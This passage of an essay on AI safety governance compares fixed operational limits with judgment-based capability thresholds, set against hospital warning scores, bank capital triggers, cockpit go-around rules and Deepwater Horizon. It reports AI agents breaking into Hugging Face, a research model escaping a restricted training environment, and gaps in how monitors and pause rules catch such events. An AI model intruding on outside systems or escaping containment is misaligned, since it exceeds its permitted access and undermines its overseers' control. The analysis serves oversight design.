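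Moving a promise out of the legal framework may protect a company less than it seems, because SB 53 also prohibits misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever it makes them. Other laws may also apply. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (California Attorney General's Office) brings the case under the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If the court agrees, a company could face legal consequences for breaking promises that it never put in a compliance document. The state is also asking for an injunction, which could change how OpenAI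 operates in a way that a $1 million penalty wouldn't.

The allegations are unproven, but the complaint already quotes a warning by current and former OpenAI employees of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control. The warning is an overall judgment and cites no threshold. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is accurate, the company's safety staff know a good deal that the Attorney General has been unable to get. SB 53 protects covered employees who report such information when they have reasonable cause to believe that it reveals a violation or a serious danger.

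## Fixed limits on operations, and designs that combine rules with judgment

In July 2026, OpenAI's disclosure was enough to establish that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and no test score was needed. But Fortune (2026) reported that at the end of the month it was still unsettled whether the break-in showed Critical ability. An employee who wanted OpenAI to halt development under its framework would have had to win that argument first. If the company had promised to stop training whenever one of its agents entered somebody else's system, she could have pointed to the disclosure.

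A promise like that is an operational limit, a fixed trigger tied to an event that people observe while running a system, such as an unexplained alarm or a filter going offline. A capability threshold, by contrast, depends on an estimate of what the model could do.

### What an event can settle

Suppose the company in the invented case has a rule to stop testing if the model connects to a computer outside the twenty practice networks, and the model does so. The product team can't object that the networks were too easy or the prompts too generous, because the rule depends on what the model did, not on what it might do to a bank. Nobody has to defend a pass mark either, since one connection is enough to stop the tests. The team can question whether the log is right, but an engineer can probably settle that the same afternoon.

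Operational limits therefore avoid much of the measurement problem, at least after an incident, but they are much less useful when there hasn't been one. A model that behaves well in 300 test runs might still misbehave once in every hundred, because a model with that rate would complete 300 independent runs without an incident about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). A product team that cites a clean record is estimating how often the model misbehaves, and the head of evaluations can challenge that estimate like any other.

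Some events also come too late to be useful triggers. A model that connects to the wrong computer may have done little damage, but if thieves copy its weights, the disaster has already happened. And a company may never observe a customer using its model to plan an attack, which is one reason thresholds for biological weapons have to rest on estimates.

Somebody also has to notice the event. AI companies mostly rely on automated monitors, which raise false alarms, so a usable limit has to specify what people do while they are unsure whether an alarm is real.

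### Thirty minutes to clear an alarm

OpenAI published a rule of this kind on 18 August 2026. When its monitoring identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams get a highest-priority alert. If they can't "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are "expected to pause the activity". OpenAI aims to send alerts within 30 minutes of detecting the activity, so a run could continue for about an hour before anyone is expected to pause it.

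The teams can keep the run going for the first half hour while they investigate. After that, the run stops if they are still unsure. A researcher who wants to continue has to find an innocent explanation in time, while a safety engineer only has to say truthfully that she isn't sure yet. Saying that in a launch meeting usually isn't enough to win the argument.

Suppose the teams get two real alarms and 40 false ones in a month. Within half an hour they can confirm half of the real ones and clear four fifths of the false ones, and they remain unsure about the rest. Under OpenAI's rule, they pause both real cases and eight false ones. If they had to show that an alarm was real before pausing, they would pause one real case and no false ones. Catching the second real case therefore takes eight unnecessary pauses, which a company can tolerate if each lasts an hour but probably not if each lasts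 a week. (The figures are invented, and they assume that nobody clears a real alarm by mistake.)

The rule also gives staff formal authority, although over something much smaller than a launch. The teams that receive the alert are supposed to pause the run without first recommending it to anyone, whereas for a release, OpenAI's safety staff advise and leaders decide.

It is less clear how much of this leverage belongs to the safety team. OpenAI's announcement doesn't cover what happens if the research team is satisfied and the safety team isn't, or who may restart a paused run. If all three teams must agree that an alarm is false, any one of them can stop a run by withholding agreement. If the research team can clear an alarm alone, the safety team may have little more than a right to know about it. "Expected to" is also weaker than "must", though Fortune (2026) described the procedures as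 calling for the teams to pause immediately.

About a month later, an alarm at the company tested these arrangements. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), a research model got out of a restricted training environment on 20 September. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have shut down automatically, but it continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If this was a highest-priority alert that nobody had cleared, the pause came about two hours late.

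The episode shows that a fixed limit, however precise, doesn't stop anything unless a person or a machine acts on it. The 30-minute limit was still of some use afterwards, because an employee could show that it had been broken just by checking the elapsed time. If the rule had asked for a "prompt" response, someone could have defended two and a half hours as prompt for a complicated system.

### From half an hour to 35 seconds

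In November 2026 OpenAI announced a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes it as halting a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. The new limit addresses the failure of 20 September, when the alert arrived quickly but the run kept going. It does not cover the time between an alert and a decision, so people have as long to decide as before.

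OpenAI's systems respond to some events without waiting for a person to decide. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that monitoring can either raise an alert or pause a job, depending on the risk. If the central system breaks down or somebody tampers with it, jobs that depend on it can't continue until it is working again. A Japanese report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that OpenAI trains its most advanced models without an internet connection, and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

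When a limit stops a job automatically, the safety team needs no leverage to stop it, and leaders have no chance to hesitate. Whoever wants to continue then has to ask for a restart, which puts the safety team in a much better position than having to interrupt a run that is going well. But someone still chooses which events cause an automatic stop, and a company can weaken the limit by reclassifying an event as one that only raises an alert.

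### Which runs a limit covers

An operational limit works only where activity is monitored. Before August 2026, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments of frontier models and on frontier training runs, which it "considered the highest-risk workloads". Some other runs in which models used tools were not monitored. OpenAI did not specify in its August announcement whether these included the runs behind the Hugging Face incident. Either way, OpenAI had used its judgment about risk to decide where an operational limit could apply, and an engineer worried about an unmonitored run would have had no alarm to point to.

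The new rule reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, provided that the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI rated High in cybersecurity. It is easy to check whether all of this work is monitored, but someone must still estimate whether the model is as capable as Sol, and the limit was supposed to avoid such estimates. Anyone who underestimates a new model would also leave it unmonitored.

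OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the models it covers, which is a reason to keep the condition narrow. If monitoring came out of a research team's fixed computing budget, the team could run about a sixth less work (1 − 1 ÷ 1.2), so it would have a good reason to argue that its model falls just short of Sol. A safety team may therefore gain more by getting the company to cover every run with tools than by shortening the 30 minutes to 20.

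### What a provisional finding did to Astra

OpenAI reached a provisional finding about Astra's cyber ability on the evening of 6 August and published it the next day. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) states that the company couldn't rule out that the model was Critical. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was expanding its safety tests and pausing some internal work. The formal designation came 25 days after the provisional finding.

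| Date in 2026 | Finding or decision | What it meant for training and release |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI can't rule out Critical ability | It pauses Astra work that falls short of stricter security controls and monitors every use of Astra as an agent |
| 18 August | OpenAI describes a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning | Many Astra workloads stay paused, and the largest planned run stays on hold |
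| 28 August | New safety and security requirements are in place | OpenAI restarts the large run it had held back |
| 1 September | OpenAI designates Astra as Critical | It also judges that the safeguards are good enough for release |

The provisional finding had a more visible effect than the formal one. By the time OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical, it had already restarted its large run, though it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. It announced the designation together with its view that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so an evaluator who waited for the formal finding before asking for a delay would have asked after the company had already judged its safeguards sufficient.

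The pauses had two causes, so it is hard to tell how much the finding alone contributed. OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks in response to the Hugging Face incident, which didn't involve Astra. On 7 August it stopped other work because of an estimate of what Astra might be able to do. No published rule seems to have specified the length of either pause.

The formal finding took longer partly because one test score wasn't enough. Astra scored 100% on a test of developing attacks from known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had already seen the material in training. It built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, which is no more tasks than the invented company has, and also had experts assess the model against well-protected software. OpenAI was probably right not to rely on the first score, but a condition that applies as soon as the company "cannot rule out" a danger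 is in force while such checks are being done.

OpenAI also set a useful condition for ending the pause on Astra work, allowing workloads to resume once they met the new security standard. It moved safety and alignment work to the secure environments first. A manager who wanted to restart a project therefore had to fix its security, a requirement that is harder to argue against than a request to wait.

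The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* questioned whether the slowdown would survive commercial pressure. OpenAI restarted the large run three weeks after the provisional finding and wrote that it had put the new requirements in place first. Because OpenAI wrote them itself while the run was paused, outsiders can't tell whether commercial pressure affected the requirements.

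The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report when it argued that August that it didn't need to pause. An Anthropic employee who wanted a pause would have had to find the weak step in that report's argument, whereas a break-in had already interrupted the work at OpenAI.

### Scores that call for a review

Several companies have deliberately combined fixed conditions with judgment. In the simplest version, a model's score triggers a review, and people decide how to respond. Google DeepMind's framework does this with "alert thresholds". *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of company policies, quotes the framework's rule that once a model reaches a threshold, corporate governance bodies will review and approve the response plan. Requiring approval gives safety staff more leverage than requiring only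 a meeting, because the people responsible for the model have to produce a plan that someone else accepts.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies behind the leading developers, has more layers. It starts with a threshold for general capability and preliminary evaluations that require few resources, then sets thresholds for early signs of danger, and finally for the dangerous abilities themselves. A crude score is acceptable in the first layer because an error there leads only to some extra testing. The company should have better evidence by the layer at which it might have to hold back a model. The head of evaluations could use the early layers to get staff and computing time months before a launch, when nobody has committed to a date yet.

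The reviews that OpenAI described in November 2026 are triggered by a planned change in a model's stage rather than by a score. A model needs one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before it goes to the public. Everyone can see when a model is about to change stage, so nobody has to show that it is dangerous before it gets reviewed. The reviews also give the safety team a chance to object before customers are waiting. Whether the objection succeeds still depends on judgment, as it presumably did when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

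### Pauses that somebody can lift

A stronger way to combine rules with judgment is a pause that begins automatically and that one named person may lift by giving written reasons. None of the leading companies seems to have published exactly this rule. OpenAI's pause of 7 August comes close, but it ended when work met a security standard, and the announcement didn't name anyone who could lift it sooner.

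In the invented case, a score above ten would hold the launch for two weeks. The chief executive could end the hold early by signing an explanation, which would go to the board and the evaluation team before the launch. Because leaders could admit that the model had crossed the threshold and still launch, they wouldn't have to deny it and would have less reason to rewrite the policy. The head of evaluations would get her two weeks unless the chief executive was willing to sign an explanation for launching sooner.

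If a pause is very hard to lift, leaders may change the rule instead, which defeats the purpose. In the earlier example, changing a rule burdens leaders with 30 units of delay, effort and criticism. Suppose they expect five launches under the rule and value avoiding the delay at 10 units each time. If they can't lift the pause, changing the rule gains them 50 units for a burden of 30, so they change it. If they can lift it at a burden of 4 units each time, five exemptions add up to only 20, and they keep the rule. Above 6 units each (30 ÷ 5), changing the rule is again the smaller burden.

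At 4 units the rule wouldn't delay any of those five launches, which is a weakness, though it would delay a launch that leaders were only slightly keen to rush. It would also leave five signed explanations, and the board could compare the fifth with what happened after the first four. A safety team that expects leaders to win most disputes might reasonably prefer this to a strict rule that disappears after the first dispute.

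Much depends on who can lift the pause. OpenAI uses a small version of the design in its products. If monitoring pauses one of Astra's tasks in ChatGPT, the user may get a request to review the action before continuing. This is convenient, but the user most wants the task finished. A chief executive with an upcoming launch has a similar conflict of interest, so a board committee would be a better choice, provided that it can meet before the launch.

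### Safety cases with required contents

As Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a safety case has to show that a system is "acceptably safe". Deciding whether the argument is good enough takes judgment, but checking whether it contains a particular piece of evidence usually doesn't. A company can therefore specify the required evidence in advance and leave the conclusion to judgment.

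OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 go some way towards this. They cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents, in which a model acted against its developers' intentions. The investigations could help safety staff most. If a company has to explain every past incident in its next safety case before it continues a training run, an engineer can object that one is missing without claiming to know whether the run is safe.

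The guidelines aren't yet that firm. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new levels of ability bring unexpected behaviour. It also expects the guidelines to change as it learns more.

The invented company could require its safety case for a launch to include the filter's failure rate, every unresolved alarm, and a signed statement by the head of evaluations. The product team would then have to report that testers beat the filter four times in 300 attempts, and that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 3.4%. It would also have to include her statement, even if she wrote that she wanted two more weeks. If the policy bars a launch without a complete case, she could hold up the launch by not signing, so the company would need a deadline for her as well.

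People can also treat a list of required contents as a form to fill in. A case may include every heading and still contain a poor argument, and reviewers with little time may check the headings rather than the argument. The list helps staff get a fact in front of decision-makers, but it helps much less when staff think the decision-makers have misunderstood the facts.

### Perplexity as a shared threshold

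On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed such a combination for the whole industry. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the company argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A developer would have to show at each threshold that its safeguards were sufficient before going further. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to help judge when a model reaches a threshold.

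A language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of a text. If it gave the piece that actually came next the probability *pᵢ*, its perplexity over *N* pieces is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*).

A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. A perfect predictor scores 1, so lower is better.

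As a fixed trigger, this has advantages over the tests that companies use for dangerous abilities. A company can calculate it on millions of pieces of text, so chance hardly affects the result, whereas chance can noticeably change the score on a test with 40 tasks. Nobody has to spend a week improving the prompts. The company can also measure it during training, well before anyone has planned a launch.

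The number still needs careful definition, because perplexity depends on how a model divides text into pieces. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each needing 1,000 bits to correct its predictions. One model divides the passage into 250 pieces and the other into 200. The first needs 4 bits per piece and has a perplexity of 16 (2⁴), while the second needs 5 and has a perplexity of 32 (2⁵). Developers would therefore have to agree on a common unit, such as the character. They would also have to agree on a text that none of their models had seen in training.

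Perplexity also gives little direct information about danger. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text, and OpenAI's pauses in August were mainly about that kind of training. The score could therefore stay level while the ability that worries a safety officer improves. OpenAI seems to recognise this limitation, since *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company wants to use perplexity alongside other tests.

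According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI hasn't proposed a figure, or decided who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way "of saying there are no limits". That fairly describes what binds anyone today, but it may be too early to judge a proposal less than a week old.

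A shared limit could still help safety staff in a way that a company's own limit can't, by answering the objection leaders often raise to delay, that rivals will carry on. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". If every developer had to prove that it could monitor its models when they reached the same score, the head of evaluations would no longer be asking her company to stop alone. But OpenAI wants the limits to loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Unless someone outside the companies has to approve each change, developers that all want to continue could agree to loosen the limit just as they reach it.

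## What numeric triggers have done in hospitals, banks, cockpits and drilling

OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alarms was less than four months old in early December 2026, too new to show what it does for safety staff. Hospitals, bank regulators and airlines have used numeric triggers for much longer, and researchers have studied how people behave under them. In the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, by contrast, a drilling crew had a worrying number but no agreed limit to compare it with.

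### Hospitals: a score that lets a nurse call a doctor

Nurses on general wards regularly measure each patient's breathing, blood pressure and other vital signs. An early warning score converts these measurements into points and adds them up. *The Scope of Nurses' Assessment of Deteriorating Patients in Coronary Care Units* sets out the points for NEWS2, the version that England's National Health Service endorses.

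Suppose a patient takes 22 breaths a minute (2 points), has an oxygen level of 95% (1 point) and has a systolic blood pressure of 101 (1 point). If everything else is normal, the score is 4. If the blood pressure falls to 100, that reading earns 2 points and the score rises to 5, the level at which nurses should normally ask for an urgent review. *The Scope of Nurses' Assessment of Deteriorating Patients in Coronary Care Units* explains that lower scores call for more frequent checks and higher scores for a specialist team.

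A junior nurse can invoke this trigger without a diagnosis. *Why do healthcare professionals fail to escalate* (O'Neill, Clyne and colleagues, 2021) combined 18 studies from seven countries that used interviews, focus groups and observation. They included interviews with 599 people, mostly nurses and doctors. In nine of the studies, staff said the score or the emergency team allowed them to ask for senior help without getting permission first.

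One British nurse described a call in the middle of the night to a doctor who had never met her and didn't know how good her judgment was. The score gave her something clear to report. In Australian interviews reported in *Developing a sociocultural framework of compliance*, another nurse said that a score of 5 gave her the confidence to demand an immediate review. The ten-network limit would also give the junior evaluator something clear to report.

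The same nurses often found calling unpleasant. One said doctors commonly responded with "stop calling me". O'Neill and colleagues found fear of a reprimand or looking stupid in seven of their 18 studies, and problems with hierarchy in eight. Some ward doctors were angry that a nurse had called an emergency team to "my patient", although a nurse at one American hospital thought this had become less common since the team's early days. Some junior doctors complained that nurses used the score to pass on responsibility.

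Interviews can show how a score helps, but not how often it brings a doctor who would otherwise have stayed away. The MERIT trial, published in *The Lancet* in 2005, provides better evidence on the number of calls. It randomly assigned 23 Australian hospitals either to introduce emergency teams with set calling criteria or to carry on as before. Hospitals with the new system made 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the others.

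But patients didn't clearly do better. The combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care was 5.3 per 1,000 admissions with the new system and 5.9 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Staff called the team for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care. The trial tested training, criteria and teams together, so it can't show how much the numeric criteria alone contributed. Staff could also call under the criteria because they were seriously worried, so some of the extra calls may have come from judgment.

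Other studies also found that staff often didn't make the required call. O'Neill and colleagues cite one study of serious adverse events in which staff strictly followed the protocol in only 8% of cases. That probably exaggerates the problem, because a patient whose nurse called in time is less likely to appear in a study of adverse events. *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems*, a review of how hospitals detect deterioration, cites a study in which staff miscalculated the score, a simple sum, for 18.9% of patients and the clinical response was inadequate in 25.9% of cases.

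### When the score is low

A low score can make it harder for a worried nurse to get help for a patient. O'Neill and colleagues quote an Australian nurse who saw a patient getting worse and other staff making poor decisions, yet nobody called the emergency team because the patient was "not sick enough". In *A qualitative exploration of escalation of care in the acute ward setting*, researchers watched staff for 55 hours and also found nurses worrying about patients whose scores hadn't reached the trigger.

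They may have good reason to worry. *Predicting patient deterioration by nurse intuition* notes that a patient having a heart attack can need emergency care despite scoring below 5. According to *Technological innovation for workload allocation in nursing care management*, a review of 23 articles found evidence that nurses rely heavily on scores rather than on assessing the patient. Neither finding measures how many warnings doctors dismissed because of a low score, but both fit the worry that a head of evaluations would have a harder time with nine networks than with no limit.

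Hospitals have responded by letting people call for help even when no numeric trigger has been met. Many emergency teams accept a call from a nurse who is simply worried. *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients* describes Martha's Rule, which the UK introduced after a 13-year-old girl died of sepsis when staff hadn't acted on her family's concerns. The rule lets anyone who is alarmed, including a relative, start an urgent review. Nurses may still be afraid to call because of worry alone. One told researchers that colleagues carried cards listing worry as a reason to call, but were frightened of being told off for wasting the team's time.

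Doctors can also change the limits for a particular patient. Someone with chronic lung disease may have abnormal readings every day, and a score that is always high is useless for detecting a change. These adjustments can in effect remove the patient from the warning system, and O'Neill and colleagues found that staff rarely reviewed them. Nobody has to reconsider an adjustment, even though the reason for it may no longer hold a few days later.

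### Banks: triggers that worked too late

A bank's capital is roughly the owners' money, which absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the public fund that insures deposits. Since 1991, US law has required regulators to sort banks into five categories by their capital ratios and to take stricter action against a bank as it falls into lower categories.

A bank becomes "undercapitalized" if its total capital falls below 8% of its risk-weighted assets, or if either of two other ratios falls below 4%. A bank that comfortably passes the two risk-weighted tests is still undercapitalized if its third ratio is 3.5%. An undercapitalized bank must produce a plan to restore its capital. If its tangible equity, a narrower measure, falls to 2% of total assets, regulators generally have to close it within 90 days.

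In banking, the people who invoke the trigger are government regulators, who already have power over the bank. That puts them in a stronger position than a nurse or a safety evaluator, but they can still be reluctant to use that power. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied 72 cases in 1991, when regulators had wide discretion, and concluded in *Bank Supervision* that regulators should have taken stronger measures in 37.

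GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) then examined how the triggers performed in the financial crisis. Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into one of the three lowest categories, and 270 of these failed. Another 25 banks failed without reaching the triggers, so about 92% of the banks that failed (270 of 295) had reached one.

In the earlier invented example, a fixed trigger had to catch only a third of dangerous models to do better than a judgment-based standard. These bank triggers caught nearly all the dangerous cases but did little to reduce the insurance fund's losses. The fund's median loss was 27.7% of assets for failed banks that had reached the triggers and 29.1% for those that hadn't. After adjusting for the banks' financial condition, GAO estimated that going through the process had reduced losses by one to three percentage points, but it couldn't rule out no effect.

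The problem was mainly that the triggers fired late, because a bank's capital usually falls only after its borrowers have stopped paying and the bank has recognised the losses. Most of the failures came in 2009 and 2010, but by the end of 2007 nonperforming loans were already about 3.2% of assets at banks that later failed, compared with 1% at healthy ones. Nearly half of the failed banks had been undercapitalized for no more than two quarters, and 40% of those that hit the triggers skipped the mildest of the three lowest capital categories.

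GAO's comparison is limited because only 25 failed banks had avoided the triggers, and those banks were generally larger and may have failed for different reasons. The comparison also leaves out any failures the triggers may have prevented. Officials said banks often hold extra capital to stay above the limits, and 46 of the banks that fell below them were dissolved with little or no loss to the fund.

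Regulators often noticed problems at banks without the triggers. GAO reviewed 252 failed banks and found that 82.5% had been on a regulator's watch list within two years of failing. At those banks, the median time from the listing to failure was 631 days. But in a separate sample of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had received no enforcement action until their last 180 days. That share fell to about 22% for later failures. Regulators therefore often recognized problems early but were slow to act on them. The fixed trigger forced them to act, but it also came late.

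The strongest evidence of leverage comes from regulators, who told GAO that the law helped state officials close the weakest banks, "often in the face of significant pressure to forbear". A state official who wants to close a popular local bank can reply that the law leaves little choice. This is the regulators' own account, and GAO didn't measure how many closures the rule made possible, but it is unusually direct testimony that a numeric trigger can protect the person who has to deliver unwelcome news.

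Regulators' judgment seems to have worked better in the calm years before the crisis. In 2007 GAO found that, in most of the cases it reviewed, regulators had responded to problems before capital fell to the trigger. But regulators waited again after the crisis. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank both had strong capital measures in 2022 and failed in March 2023. According to GAO, supervisors had identified many concerns at the two banks as early as 2018 but had issued no enforcement actions. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) put the estimated cost to the insurance fund at $22.5 billion.

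In both 2011 and 2024, GAO recommended earlier triggers based on factors other than capital. It also asked the Federal Reserve to set measurable criteria for when supervisors should escalate a concern. GAO acknowledged that earlier triggers would lead regulators to intervene in more banks that were never going to fail.

### Cockpits: a limit that most crews ignore

Airlines call a landing approach stable when the plane is on course, at the right speed and descending steadily. The Flight Safety Foundation, an aviation safety nonprofit, has recommended that planes be stable by 1,000 feet above the ground in poor visibility and by 500 feet in clear conditions. Common signs of instability include flying more than 20 knots above the reference landing speed or descending faster than 1,000 feet a minute. Most airlines require a crew that misses any criterion to go around, which means climbing away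 and trying again.

Both pilots can read these numbers on their instruments, and the required action usually takes only a few minutes. Yet Blajev and Curtis (2017) report in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* that only about 3% of unstable approaches end in a go-around. They also report that 3.5% to 4% of all approaches are unstable. At 4%, 100,000 approaches would include 4,000 unstable ones, and crews would go around in about 120 of them.

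They took the 3% figure from earlier industry analyses, which they call somewhat subjective, rather than from their own survey. Several organisations that tracked compliance privately gave them figures between 3% and 5%. The exact number is uncertain, but non-compliance is clearly the norm. A couple of airlines told them that their crews complied almost every time. If that is accurate, numeric limits don't inevitably lead to low compliance.

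To find out why crews land anyway, the researchers surveyed 2,340 pilots online. If a pilot had both gone around and landed from an unstable approach within the past five years, the researchers randomly chose which of the two the pilot should describe. This makes it less likely that the results only reflect differences between cautious and bold pilots. Memory can still distort the answers, because a pilot who landed safely may remember the approach as less dangerous than it felt.

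Pilots who described landing rated the danger at 2.4 on a six-point scale and tended to think their company's criteria were unrealistic. Those who described going around rated the danger at 4.2. Pilots thought they could still correct some problems, such as excess speed, down to about 500 feet. They had a reason to doubt the criteria, since the guidelines allowed a plane circling to land to line up with the runway as low as 300 feet.

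Fear of the company doesn't explain much of this. The pilots who described landing rated company pressure to land as having very little influence on the decision, and only 4% of them thought their company reprimanded crews for going around. Just 45% thought it reprimanded crews for landing from an unstable approach. The written rule was strict, but breaking it usually had no consequence, and the plane usually landed safely.

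Hierarchy played some part. Pilots who had landed were more likely than those who had gone around to say that the authority structure in the cockpit inhibited them from calling for a go-around. Among pilots who described going around, 56% remembered somebody prompting a go-around, compared with 13% of those who described landing. This suggests that speaking up helps, although people are also more likely to speak up when an approach is obviously bad.

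Blajev and Curtis recommend more factual callouts, in which a pilot or an automated system states a measurement instead of an opinion. This makes it easier for an inexperienced first officer to correct a senior captain. They also prefer callouts that the crew must make every time. If a pilot has to speak only when something is wrong, silence could mean that all is well, that the pilot missed the problem, or that the pilot was afraid to mention it.

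Managers had done little about the breaches. Only 32% of the 128 managers in a second survey said they knew the industry's compliance rate, and those who offered an estimate put it at 20% on average. More than a third didn't agree that they debriefed every crew that broke the policy. Airlines' monitoring programmes tended to report an approach only when it had exceeded more than one limit, even though exceeding one was usually enough for the policy to apply. Few managers completed the survey, and the researchers suspect that those who did were more concerned than most.

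The managers who saw the greatest risk were more likely to hold jobs where they could only make recommendations. Many AI evaluators are in the same position. They may know before their leaders do that staff have stopped treating a limit as binding, but the limit can't help them if those leaders never ask how often staff ignore it.

The proposed remedy allows some flexibility. Blajev and Curtis give the example of a rule that the plane must touch down within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway. If company rules permit, a crew landing on a long, dry runway might agree before descending to allow ten seconds. The pilots then make the exception before they are low, busy and eager to land.

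Going around also has risks. Flight crews reported that one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits. So a lower threshold would not necessarily make flying safer, and pilots who think some go-arounds are unnecessary may sometimes be right.

### Deepwater Horizon: a test with no pass mark

On 20 April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig was preparing to seal BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and leave it for later. They first ran a negative pressure test, which lowers the pressure inside a well to check that its steel casing and cement will keep oil and gas out (gCaptain, 2010).

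If the seal holds, the pressure should stay at zero after the crew releases it, but in the drill pipe it climbed to 1,400 pounds per square inch. The *Chief Counsel's Report*, part of the presidential commission's investigation, found that government regulations didn't tell the crew how to run the test or what result would count as a pass. Neither BP nor Transocean, which owned the rig, had a standard procedure for it.

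The people on the rig discussed the reading, and some attributed it to a "bladder effect", in which heavy fluid above a rubber seal was supposedly pushing on the fluid below. They then tested the well through a different pipe, where the pressure stayed at zero, and accepted that result without resolving the first. An early congressional account, quoted in emptywheel's *BP Fixed a Negative Pressure Test Before the Well Blew* (2010), puts the decision to proceed at 8 p.m. The well blew out less than two hours later. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) records 11 deaths and 17 injuries.

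Bartlit Beck's *Presidential Oil Spill Commission Releases Report from Chief Counsel, Fred Bartlit*, a summary from the chief counsel's own law firm, faults BP's supervisors on the rig for accepting "facially implausible explanations". One supervisor was still defending the bladder effect to senior engineers several days after the explosion, which suggests that he sincerely believed it. People who want to finish a job can dismiss a bad result without lying if they find an explanation that satisfies them.

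A written standard could have helped a doubtful crew member if it had required zero pressure in both pipes and a call to engineers on shore if either showed more. The crew member would not have needed to disprove the bladder effect to stop the crew from continuing. The supervisors could still have broken the rule, as most pilots do with theirs, but agreeing on an explanation among themselves would not have satisfied it.

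It was also unclear who could decide what. Bartlit Beck reports that a recent reorganisation at BP seems to have affected decisions in the weeks before the blowout, and quotes a message in which somebody asked, "What is my authority?" A pass mark would not have resolved this unless the standard also named the person who could approve an exception.

This is one accident, and the investigators knew how it had ended. Crews on other rigs may have explained away strange readings and been right, in which case nobody would have investigated them. The lack of a standard didn't protect BP from blame. The Department of Justice (2012), in a heading in a court filing in its case against the company, described the test as "The Epitome of Gross Negligence". But a finding of fault years later doesn't help somebody who has doubts while the test is under way.

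### How the four fields compare

The four cases differ in what people could see, how much warning they had and what they would have lost by acting. The last row adds the invented AI company.

| Setting | What people can observe | Delay in the signal | Burden of acting, and who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital ward | Vital signs at the bedside | Short, if staff take readings often enough | A doctor's time, and possible hostility towards the nurse |
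| Bank | Capital ratios in quarterly reports | Often a year or more behind bad loans | Owners may lose their investment, and regulators face pressure |
| Cockpit | Speed, height and descent on the instruments | Almost none | Fuel and a few minutes for the airline, and some risk for everyone on board |
| Deepwater Horizon | Pressure in two pipes | Almost none | Hours of expensive rig time, mostly for BP |
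| Invented AI launch | Success on twenty practice networks | None before release, but the test may not predict real attacks | Two weeks of lost sales for the company, and friction for the evaluator |

Cockpit triggers have the clearest signal and one of the least disruptive responses, but pilots' compliance is very low. Bank regulators complied with their triggers much more reliably, even though closing a bank is drastic. The law required regulators to act, and auditors later checked whether they had, while pilots were mostly left to enforce the limit on themselves.

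Personal danger doesn't guarantee caution either. Pilots can die in a crash, and the people on the Deepwater Horizon were working above the well. They had stronger reasons to avoid a disaster than most AI executives, whose products could harm people far away. They accepted the risk because they had convinced themselves it was small.

### What carries over to AI companies

The hospital evidence applies best to triggers that bring in someone to make a decision. A score helps a nurse get a doctor to the bedside, but the doctor still decides what to do. An AI company could similarly let any evaluator summon a senior reviewer when a model crosses a limit. The evidence is weaker for triggers that stop a launch, because a company gives up much more by stopping a launch than a doctor does by visiting a patient.

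Companies could also copy the worry criterion, which would let the head of evaluations ask for the same review at nine networks as at thirteen without first arguing that the limit was wrong. She would also need protection from annoyed colleagues, because nurses who were allowed to call were often still afraid to. Any exception to a limit should expire after a set time, so that a decision made for one model doesn't carry over unnoticed to the next.

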